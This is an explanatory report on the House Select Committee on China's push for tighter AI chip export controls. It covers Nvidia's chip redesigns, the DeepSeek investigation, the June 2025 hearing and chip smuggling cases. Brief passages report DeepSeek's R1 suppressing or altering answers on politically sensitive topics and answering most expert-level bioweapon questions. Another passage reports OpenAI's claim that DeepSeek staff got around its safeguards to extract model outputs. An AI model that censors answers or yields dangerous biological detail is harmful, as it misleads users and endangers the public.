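# The House Select Committee on the CCP and AI chip export controls, 2024–2025

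## The committee, its powers and the chip rules it wanted to tighten

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, now called the House Select Committee on China, is a temporary committee of the US House of Representatives. The House created it in January 2023 to investigate China's rivalry with the United States and recommend policy. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, became its chair in April 2024. Under Moolenaar, the committee pressed the Commerce Department, particularly its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, to restrict China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips.

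Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train an AI model, then use more to run it. The Californian company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Moolenaar wants export controls to keep China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware" (Nextgov, *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, 2025).

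### What the committee can and cannot do

*H. Res. 11* (2023), the U.S. House of Representatives resolution that created the Select Committee, gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". The committee can only investigate, hold public hearings and submit policy recommendations. It can propose legislation but, unlike a standing committee such as Foreign Affairs, cannot amend a bill and send it to the full House.

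Its members get round this by introducing bills as individual legislators. In May 2024 Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, helped introduce the ENFORCE Act, a bill to let BIS control exports of AI systems. The committee publicised the bill as its leaders' work in *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024). The lead sponsor, however, was Michael McCaul, then chair of Foreign Affairs, and the bill went to his committee, which approved it 43 to 3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). It did not become law.

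The Select Committee is better equipped to investigate. It can subpoena testimony and documents much as a standing committee can, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). Under the Select Committee's *Committee Rules*, the chair alone issues subpoenas, witnesses at hearings testify under oath, and a formal report needs a majority vote. The rules don't require a majority vote for letters, which made up most of the committee's chip work in 2024. Who signed each letter therefore matters, since members of both parties signed some and only Republicans signed others.

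Ignoring a letter that asks for documents carries no penalty in itself. In November 2024 the committee gave Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking machines, until 1 December to provide data on its China sales. Lam obtained an extension to 19 December but missed that deadline, DIGITIMES reported. The committee, which also had the power to issue a subpoena, then publicly rebuked the company and demanded full compliance.

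When the House renewed the committee in January 2025, it changed the mandate set in 2023 from investigating the Chinese Communist Party's progress and its competition with the United States to recommending ways to counter the party's threats. The new mandate makes the committee an advocate, so its reports are best read as a case for action. Krishnamoorthi remained the senior Democrat until January 2026, when Ro Khanna of California took over. The present mandate runs out with this Congress. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) soon published a plea from Moolenaar to keep the committee going. The new majority will decide in January 2027 whether to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* favours keeping it with a different mandate.

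### How a chip export control works

BIS publishes technical limits for chips. To send China a chip above those limits, a company must apply for a licence, which BIS can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. Below the limits, the seller needs no licence for most Chinese buyers.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions, and suppliers may need a licence to ship them even products that others can buy freely. The telecoms company Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and BusinessLIVE (2024) described the licence its suppliers need as special and difficult to obtain. The first Trump administration nevertheless licensed Intel to sell Huawei laptop processors from 2020, and Republican legislators were still protesting in April 2024, when Huawei unveiled a laptop with an Intel AI chip. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the review policy that BIS attaches to each listing.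 Under a "presumption of denial" an application will normally fail, while "case-by-case review" gives it a real chance.

The controls on Nvidia's chips began in 2022, under President Biden. The Trump administration kept them and added to them in April 2025, as the Washington consultancy ML Strategies (2025) noted. In the table below, the starting dates are when Nvidia launched its products, and the closing dates are when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, as the company disclosed to investors.

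| Nvidia chip | On sale to China without a licence | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 to 26 August 2022 | Already on the market when the controls began |
| H100 | Never | Licence requirement came before the first general deliveries |
| H800 | March 2023 to 23 October 2023 | An H100 with slower links between chips |
| H20 | Early 2024 to 9 April 2025 | Far less computing power than the H100, but fast memory |
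| H200 | Never | An H100 with more and faster memory; case-by-case review of licences since January 2026 |

The two middle rows of dates come from chip redesigns. Under the October 2022 limits, a chip needed an export licence if both its computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips were above set thresholds. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second, and the H100 reached 900. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, kept nearly the same computing power, and sold the result as the H800. Slow links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but each H800 could still calculate about as fast as an H100.

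BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. It instead set limits on computing power and on computing power per unit of chip area, so that nobody could avoid the rule by joining up several small, dense chips. On the BIS scale, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers involved, the H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia built the H20 to score 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and a faster connection to that memory, neither of which the rule restricted. Memory speed largely governs how quickly a trained model can produce text, which is known as inference, so the H20 was good for inference despite being poor for training. The April 2025 licence requirement closed this gap in the rule by taking memory and link speeds into account.

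Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi concluded that BIS must update its limits often. Writing for the House Select Committee on China (2025) on 29 January, they called the H800 the first chip Nvidia had designed specifically to fall outside US controls. That is slightly wrong, since Nvidia released the A800, a slowed-down A100, about four months earlier. The correction helps their argument, because it means Nvidia had a compliant product ready within weeks of the first rule. The H20 then stayed on sale without restriction for more than a year.

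The government allowed licensed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, and the January 2026 rule made licensed H200 sales possible under certain conditions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists independent testing in the United States among the requirements.

### Letters and requests in 2024

ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (June 2024) suggested that the committee's most consequential work might already be done. The article began with successes on American investment in China, fentanyl ingredients and the inspection of small packages. Most of the committee's chip work came later.

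The committee started with the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42, an AI holding company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. A second phase would involve exporting sensitive US technology. On 10 July Moolenaar and McCaul sent the White House a letter, which the House Select Committee on China (2024) published. They wanted no technology to move until the National Intelligence Council had assessed G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the risk that American technology would pass through G42 to China. Committee staff visited the region the following week to discuss Nvidia-type chips bound for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A committee spokesperson told the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper that the UAE's ambassador cited the letter when staff sought meetings.

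In October the committee turned to Huawei, which could no longer buy the best American chips and was trying to make its own. On 15 October Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi urged Japan's ambassador to tighten controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. They warned that Washington might otherwise impose its own curbs on Japanese companies, The Japan Times (2024) reported. A day later the committee's two leaders asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to cut off American equipment to what they called Huawei's clandestine chip network (House Select Committee on China, 2024). They named three firms that were not on the Entity List: Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn. Unlisted Chinese companies could still buy fairly mature chipmaking equipment without Washington's approval, the South China Morning Post explained.

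The evidence in that letter is uneven. Bloomberg's reporting and a study by Merics, a German research institute, support the general claim that Huawei was building chip plants through other firms. But for SwaySure's ownership and its research with Huawei, the letter cites a Baidu discussion forum and a Baidu question-and-answer page. BIS put all three firms on the Entity List on 2 December, so it evidently either found the evidence sufficient or had better evidence of its own.

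The listings came seven weeks after the request, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) pointed out that the committee's leaders had pushed for sanctions on some of the firms. The timing may reflect the committee's influence, but BIS may well have already drafted the listings, since the October letter refers to negotiations under way between Commerce and US allies.

On 4 December, Chairman Moolenaar, signing alone for the House Select Committee on China (2024), welcomed the listings and the new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but attacked the rest of the rule. Only SiEn faced a presumption of denial; SwaySure and Pengxinxu could still obtain some American technology. BIS had left out the memory maker CXMT and set different terms for different plants of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. A research firm had found two SMIC plants joined by a bridge for moving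 silicon wafers, so a machine licensed for one could easily serve the other. Moolenaar asked BIS to close the loopholes before the administration left office and to preserve its records for the incoming team.

Between those two letters, chips made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei was barred from having them made there. In a statement that the House Select Committee on China (2024) released on 23 October, Moolenaar called this "a catastrophic failure of US export control policy" and demanded answers from BIS and TSMC about how many chips were involved. The Chinese chip designer Sophgo had placed the order. In January 2025 the Biden administration responded with a rule that made chip manufacturers scrutinise customers who might be fronts, as Alper later recounted. On 28 October Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also urged controls on silicon photonics, chips that move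 data with light.

Nvidia could freely sell its H20 chip to China throughout this period, but the letters of 10 July, 16 October and 4 December do not mention it. The committee's leaders asked for export controls on the H20 in the letter of 29 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones.

By then they had endorsed a much broader framework that BIS was about to publish. It would require licences worldwide for advanced GPUs and for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed AI models. On 2 January, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on China (2025) strongly encouraged Raimondo to go ahead with it. Their reason was that Chinese companies were obtaining the use of American chips through foreign subsidiaries and through remote access (using chips in a data centre abroad over the cloud),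 neither of which a rule confined to shipments to China would cover.

They also asked for "clear redlines" for other countries, according to Axios (2025), which first obtained the letter. A country that hosts a PLA base, or has a comparable arrangement with China's forces or intelligence services, would get no advanced American GPUs, and one that hosts Huawei cloud infrastructure would face restrictions on access to closed model weights. They wanted BIS to revise the rules routinely, using the latest intelligence, rather than only once a year. The two leaders accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the draft's complexity, and they still worried about G42. But they now saw foreign demand for American AI as a chance to pull countries away from Beijing, a more hopeful view of such deals than Moolenaar and McCaul had taken in July.

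### The machines that make chips

In a parallel inquiry, the committee wrote in November 2024 to the five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Lam failed to answer on time. In its *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024), the committee requested data including revenue from listed Chinese entities, licence applications and each company's 30 largest Chinese customers. The resulting report, *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), put Chinese purchases from the five at $38 billion in 2024, about 39 per cent of their combined sales. Moolenaar accused the companies of growing their profits at the expense of national security, MeriTalk reported. Most of this trade was legal, however, so the figure mainly reflects how much the rules allowed, not violations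 of them. The committee therefore recommended broader bans on equipment sales to China, coordinated with allies.

### The kinds of evidence

The committee had no such set of answers from every major seller of AI chips, and it built its case from several kinds of material. Analysts estimated figures that outsiders can't count directly, such as how many restricted chips a Chinese company owns. These estimates are only as reliable as their inputs, and three that rely on the same informant provide about as much evidence as one.

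Company filings are more reliable, because a company that misleads its investors faces legal consequences, but their figures are compiled for accounting purposes. In the letter of 29 January 2025, the committee's leaders cited Singapore's 22 per cent share of Nvidia's quarterly revenue as a reason for stricter licensing there. Nvidia assigned that revenue by billing address, so the share does not show how many chips went on to China.

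Internal records can show what a company's staff knew and did. Moolenaar relied on documents from Nvidia when he described the company's technical support for DeepSeek (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Outsiders, however, see only the passages the committee chooses to publish. Expert witnesses can explain under oath how smuggling or remote access works, but their estimates may still be second-hand.

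Criminal cases offer the most detail about diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries that the rules bar. The details include named defendants, shipments, dates and payments. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) cites a $2.5 billion prosecution announced the month before. Such a case remains an allegation until there is a plea or a verdict. Proven cases, added together, give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, and the total could be slightly or many times higher.

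## The DeepSeek investigation: estimates, filings and Nvidia's records

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering, and that rivalled the best American models. DeepSeek said training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.576 million. Investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed, and Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to TechSpot.

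On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report approved by the committee's leaders from both parties. *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and running on restricted Nvidia chips that it should not have been able to buy. The committee had some material of its own, including Chinese corporate filings and a written statement from OpenAI, but its evidence on chips was all public and came from an analysts' newsletter, Nvidia's accounts and press reports. The committee therefore wrote cautiously that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" Nvidia's chips and "reportedly utilizes" tens of thousands of restricted ones.

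### Sixty thousand chips

The newsletter came from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They put the H100s and H800s at about 10,000 each, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. High-Flyer also had 10,000 of the older A100s. The committee added the Hopper chips and the A100s to get a total of "at least" 60,000.

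| Chip | Estimated number | On sale to China without a licence | Combined computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 | About 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | March to October 2023 | About 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | About 4,500 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 10,000 |

The last column uses the BIS scale, on which an A100 scores 4,992 and an H100 about 15,800.

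DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought 50,000 of the estimated 60,000 chips lawfully. Patel and colleagues noted that High-Flyer acquired its A100s in 2021, before any controls existed. The H800 was on open sale for seven months, and Nvidia was still selling the H20 freely when the estimate appeared. Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months, so 30,000 would have been about 3 per cent of the supply.

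The committee described these chips as "currently restricted from export", which is accurate but does not indicate when anyone bought them. A licence requirement applies to shipments after it takes effect and does not make chips already delivered illegal. The H20 needed a licence only from 9 April, a week before the report came out. This change alone doubled the number of restricted chips in the estimate, from 30,000 to 60,000, without DeepSeek acquiring any more.

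If 10,000 H100s were in China, though, somebody had almost certainly broken the rules to get them there. Nvidia told investors in early 2025 that it had received no licences to ship its restricted chips to China, and that as far as it knew its partners and customers had received none either. The H100s would have made up a sixth of the chips but more than a third of the computing power.

It is less clear whether the chips were in China. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to them and described them as somewhat geographically distributed, although they also thought the company mostly ran its own data centres. Until October 2023 the licence requirement depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have bought H100s for data centres in many other countries, or rented them there. The article states the number as a belief and refers readers to the firm's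 own model of the chip market. It names no seller and describes no shipment. TechSpot and other outlets repeated the estimate without adding evidence.

The committee's later descriptions of the estimate were less careful. In the press release that accompanied the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". But SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use between them for all purposes, including the hedge fund's trading. In a letter of 18 July, the House Select Committee on China (2025) told the Commerce Department that its April report had "detailed" how H20s directly enabled the development of R1. The April report lists the 30,000 H20s and recommends restricting the chip, but it contains no such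 account.

In a December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a more direct allegation: press reports that DeepSeek had come to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips. If the reports are correct, they describe DeepSeek's supply in late 2025, but they don't show which chips it had used to build R1.

### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

The committee pointed to Singapore as a possible route for restricted chips to reach China. It calculated from Nvidia's filings that in January 2022 China accounted for 25 per cent of the company's revenue and Singapore for less than 5 per cent. After the export controls began, their shares reversed, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue. The committee thought these figures raised the question of whether Chinese customers were arranging to divert chips sold through Singapore.

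A more ordinary explanation is that Nvidia records sales by billing address. Nvidia said that many large American and European companies buy through their Singapore offices and have the chips delivered elsewhere, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025). On 18 February the minister Tan See Leng told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and that large enterprises and the government there used most of them (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025)). That figure covered the three months to October 2024, Heijmans (2025) reported. When the committee published its report, Nvidia replied that products billed to Singapore went to other places, including the United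 States and Taiwan, "not to China", according to Claims Journal (2025).

Some weeks later, Nvidia reported that it had billed $9.0 billion, or 20 per cent of its revenue, to Singapore in the quarter to 27 April 2025. Customers based in the United States had placed over 99 per cent, by value, of the orders for export-controlled data-centre chips billed there. Orders billed to Singapore for those chips from customers based elsewhere therefore came to less than $90 million.

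So invoicing accounts for nearly all of Singapore's share. Companies centralise their invoices there, so one would expect the gap between billing and shipments that the committee found suspicious. But Nvidia's figures can't rule out smuggling, because they are based on the customer Nvidia invoices. If an American server maker bought chips, built them into machines and sold those to an intermediary who sent them to China, Nvidia would still have recorded a sale to a US customer. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the billing location.

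The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports to DeepSeek, but the *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs shows that the charges were for suspected fraud.

The committee's comparison cannot be repeated with Nvidia's current accounts. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, the company began sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, and stopped listing Singapore separately. On the new basis, Chinese customers supplied 19 per cent of revenue in the year to January 2025 and 9 per cent in the following year. This is closer to what the committee wanted to know, because a Chinese company's purchases now count as Chinese wherever it is billed. The new figures could still miss purchases by a front company registered elsewhere.

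### Copied outputs and a stretched percentage

The committee had better evidence for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models. OpenAI had told the committee in writing that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. However, OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the report doesn't include the account records that outsiders would need to check OpenAI's claims.

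DeepSeek later acknowledged in a paper in *Nature* that V3's training data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's systems. It said they had come in by accident with ordinary web pages, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. The two companies agree that OpenAI's text was in the data but disagree about how it got there. The committee called the practice unlawful, but the breach it documented was of OpenAI's terms of use.

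The committee's press release misstated the report's finding on censorship. The report said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 per cent of cases, but the press release said that "more than 85%" of DeepSeek's responses were altered or suppressed. The figure comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, by Webster, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo. Webster put 1,360 prompts to R1, all on subjects that Chinese authorities were likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence. R1 refused 1,156 of them, exactly 85 per cent. Most of those it answered weren't specific enough to China to trigger a refusal. The test doesn't measure how often R1 censors ordinary users' questions, and most people asking for help with code or a recipe would never encounter such a refusal.

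The press release also wrongly states that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, ordered a modified chip for China after the October 2023 restrictions. According to the report, he gave that order in 2022, in anticipation of the first controls.

### What the committee demanded from Nvidia

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Huang on the day they published the report. ML Strategies quoted them as arguing that DeepSeek's ability to build such advanced models "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist". They asked for details of every customer in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and of the chips' end users. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore and set a deadline of 30 April, Claims Journal reported. They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and related entities, and its contracts with Chinese organisations subject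 to US restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware.

The customer list was the most promising of these requests because it might have shown purchases out of proportion to a buyer's business. Neither SemiAnalysis's estimate nor Nvidia's accounts could show this. Nvidia responded publicly that it follows the government's directions "to the letter".

The legislators' reasoning had a weak point, because good engineering can also produce a good model. Patel and colleagues, whose estimate the committee had used, credited DeepSeek with technical advances. One method cut the working memory needed to answer each query by about 93 per cent. V3 is also a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on any given word. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, pointed out that the Center for Strategic and International Studies,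 a Washington think tank, had warned in March against treating DeepSeek's achievements as merely theft and propaganda.

### What the records showed

Nine months later, on 28 January 2026, Moolenaar quoted some of Nvidia's records in a letter to Lutnick, which he alone signed and the House Select Committee on China published. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train far more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to an internal Nvidia report he quoted, V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's models as a supported product for business customers, and had used R1 to write code for its own chips.

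DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, lists 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the full cluster would take 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The cluster of 2,048 chips was about a fifth of the H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate and 3 per cent of the 60,000 chips. The final training of V3 therefore needed no H100s, and Nvidia had sold H800s to China without a licence for most of 2023. DeepSeek could still have had access to 60,000 chips, because the GPU-hours leave out earlier experiments, the later training that turned V3 into R1, and the computing needed to answer users. Patel and colleagues put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and noted that all AI laboratories own many more chips than they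 use for a single run.

The quotations are also weaker evidence of Nvidia's role than they appear in the letter. The phrase about co-design and the sentence about GPU-hours both appear word for word in DeepSeek's public technical report. Nvidia's staff evidently repeated DeepSeek's description of its work, so the quotations don't confirm the number of hours or who did the engineering. Other records may well show substantial help, and Moolenaar quoted Nvidia as saying that the relationship was partly meant to "improve NVIDIA's products". Judging how much Nvidia contributed would require the engineers' correspondence, and the letter includes almost none of it.

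The quotations concern V3, the model R1 was built on, and not R1's later training in reasoning. Moolenaar, however, presented them as evidence of how Nvidia improved R1, as did Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

The records also weaken the argument the committee's leaders had made to Huang in April 2025, that DeepSeek's success was a sign that restricted chips were reaching China. Moolenaar later attributed that success to unusually efficient use of H800s, with Nvidia's help. Both could be true, but the more of DeepSeek's success this efficiency explains, the less reason there is to infer smuggling from the quality of the model.

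Moolenaar objected that Nvidia's technical support had allowed DeepSeek to get near-leading performance from chips that US policy had intended as a handicap. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping. DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time, he wrote, and nothing public identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate customer entitled to standard technical support.

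### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

Moolenaar's evidence of military use came mainly from an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, which drew on Chinese military procurement records. He also cited accounts of DeepSeek's models being used in military hospitals and in units that plan defence mobilisation, and of trials for command and intelligence work. This is reasonable evidence that parts of the PLA use the models, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and anyone can run them without its help. Moolenaar's letter describes the American security company CrowdStrike doing so to test R1. US officials nevertheless believe that DeepSeek is aiding the military, according to earlier Reuters reporting cited in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

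The committee put the case more bluntly on X, writing of Nvidia technology that "ends up powering China's military", according to AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026). The evidence supports a less direct link, in which DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia chips and released it publicly, and the PLA then used it.

Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare", and that it made no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology. This doesn't address the development of a Chinese model on American chips, though it may be a fair reply about whose chips the PLA uses. In its published statement, Nvidia also did not dispute the technical help.

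In January 2026, Moolenaar sought to influence how the Commerce Department enforced its new rule on the H200, which requires exporters to certify that the chips won't serve military users. By his account, Nvidia could not have known in 2024 where DeepSeek's work would end up, so a seller's certification about a civilian laboratory gives little assurance. The same problem applies to any Chinese developer that publishes its models, even if the buyer and seller are honest. Moolenaar wanted the rule strictly enforced even if that stopped all H200 exports to China.

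## Testimony and smuggling cases

On 25 June 2025, ten weeks after publishing its DeepSeek report, the committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". It heard three witnesses. Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Mark Beall helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now heads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and leads its policy work. All three supported export controls, and none represented a company that sells chips.

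### What the witnesses argued

Beall argued most directly for tighter controls. He called it a "dereliction of duty" that China's military could freely buy, steal and download American technology, according to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He also said smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024.

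Beall credited that estimate to researchers at the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who had published a range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. He gave the members a single figure and did not tell them how uncertain it was. The low end of the range is no more than the number of H100s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek alone could use, while the high end would make smuggling one of China's main sources of computing power.

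Beall added that existing controls had "a number of very glaring gaps", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). He wanted Congress to require location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country it was exported to, and to control remote access through the cloud. Only location verification deals with smuggling. In a later report, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bought large volumes of advanced chips lawfully and got around the controls through cloud services.

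Mahnken considered export controls essential but doubted they would be enough. When Moolenaar asked about the lessons of Cold War nuclear controls, Mahnken replied that adversaries adapt, so controls need a broader strategy around them, according to Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). In his opening statement, he described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. He thought the United States could lose either by holding itself back out of fear or by carelessly letting China take its innovations and data.

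In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) linked chip policy to how soon developers could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He believed they could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. He recommended stronger chip controls, export restrictions on some model weights, and more government testing of models.

Clark also brought new evidence. Anthropic had tested both the original R1 and the version DeepSeek released in May 2025, and judged each to be about six months behind the American frontier on some tests relevant to national security. In one test, a model had to speed up the training of another model:

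| Model or person | Median speed-up |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (October 2024) | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | 400% |

DeepSeek's newer model also refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13.

This was first-hand evidence, unlike Beall's number, but it came from a competitor of DeepSeek, and tighter controls would handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic kept the tests private so that developers couldn't train models to pass them, but this also prevented outsiders from checking the results. Clark did report one result that went against his company: R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation about biological weapons. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic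 managed its conflicts of interest. According to Nimitz Tech, Clark said Anthropic aimed to win by making trustworthy AI and welcomed diverse viewpoints, neither of which removed the conflict.

The results also can't show that export controls caused DeepSeek's lag. A company with fewer chips might fall six months behind, but so might one that started later or had less money. Clark wrote that the controls had already limited China's ability to make advanced chips in quantity, but gave no figures.

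Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked the witnesses how close China was to matching TSMC and ASML, and Clark said it was several years behind. Torres also raised the flawed chip specifications that had let Nvidia sell the H800 and H20, and Clark called for more technical staff to design and enforce the rules. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked about data centres abroad, Beall warned that foreign control of them could compromise American security. Clark was more open to the spread of American technology, as long as the platforms were secure and accountable.

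The witnesses disagreed more about AI itself. Johnson asked whether attention to safety would slow the United States down. Clark thought safety would help American companies compete, as safety features had helped carmakers, while Mahnken agreed that too much caution could slow the country down. Beall saw a second race, against time, to keep control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such systems looked imminent and uncontrollable, he would consider narrow talks with Beijing on reducing the risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, welcomed signs that members were taking such risks seriously, but complained that most of the discussion assumed the United States had to "win" without explaining what winning would achieve.

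### The Singapore arrests

None of the three opening statements described an actual shipment of smuggled chips, though a possible example had already emerged in Singapore. Police there searched 22 places and arrested nine people on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. They accused the men of misleading suppliers about who would end up with servers that the prosecution later valued at $390 million. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. He said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

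The arrests came four weeks after the committee leaders' letter of 29 January, which had urged stricter licensing for Singapore, although *DeepSeek Unmasked* says they came immediately after it. According to Shanmugam, the investigation followed an anonymous tip. Searching 22 places also takes some preparation. American pressure may have made the case more urgent, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

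### Prosecutions in the United States

The US Justice Department announced three notable cases in the second half of 2025.

| Case | Announced | Chips and value | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | August | H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two Chinese nationals charged |
| Florida | November | About 400 A100s; over $3.89 million in transfers from China | Four people indicted |
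| Texas | December | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | One company and its owner had pleaded guilty; two other men charged |

In the California case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants set up a company soon after the October 2022 controls and shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia. The National (2025) reported that the Florida defendants were two US citizens and two Chinese nationals living in the United States. The 400 older A100 chips they allegedly exported had about as much computing power as 126 H100s on the BIS scale, and would add little to any military's total. Investigators disrupted two further shipments, of H100s and H200s. The committee responded on X that "we cannot allow American innovation to fuel Beijing's military ambitions".

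The Texas case is the strongest evidence of smuggling from 2025, because the company, Hao Global, and its owner admitted the offences. Beall's figures imply a price of $20,000 a chip, so $160 million would buy about 8,000 chips, or 8 per cent of Beall's estimate for 2024. The comparison is rough because the Texas trade ran from October 2024 to May 2025 and some of the chips never left the United States.

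Journalists found signs of a much larger trade. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing sales contracts and people in the business, reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months and that sellers were openly advertising them on Chinese social media. The $2.5 billion prosecution that Moolenaar cited in April 2026 is several times larger than the Singapore and American cases of 2025 combined. If prosecutors prove it, the minimum amount of smuggling established in court will rise sharply, and the scale Beall described will look more plausible.

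### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025, three months after the Singapore charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's systems were too big and heavy to carry off unnoticed. But the Singapore servers had travelled to Malaysia as commercial goods, and smugglers who list a false buyer in the paperwork don't need to hide the machines.

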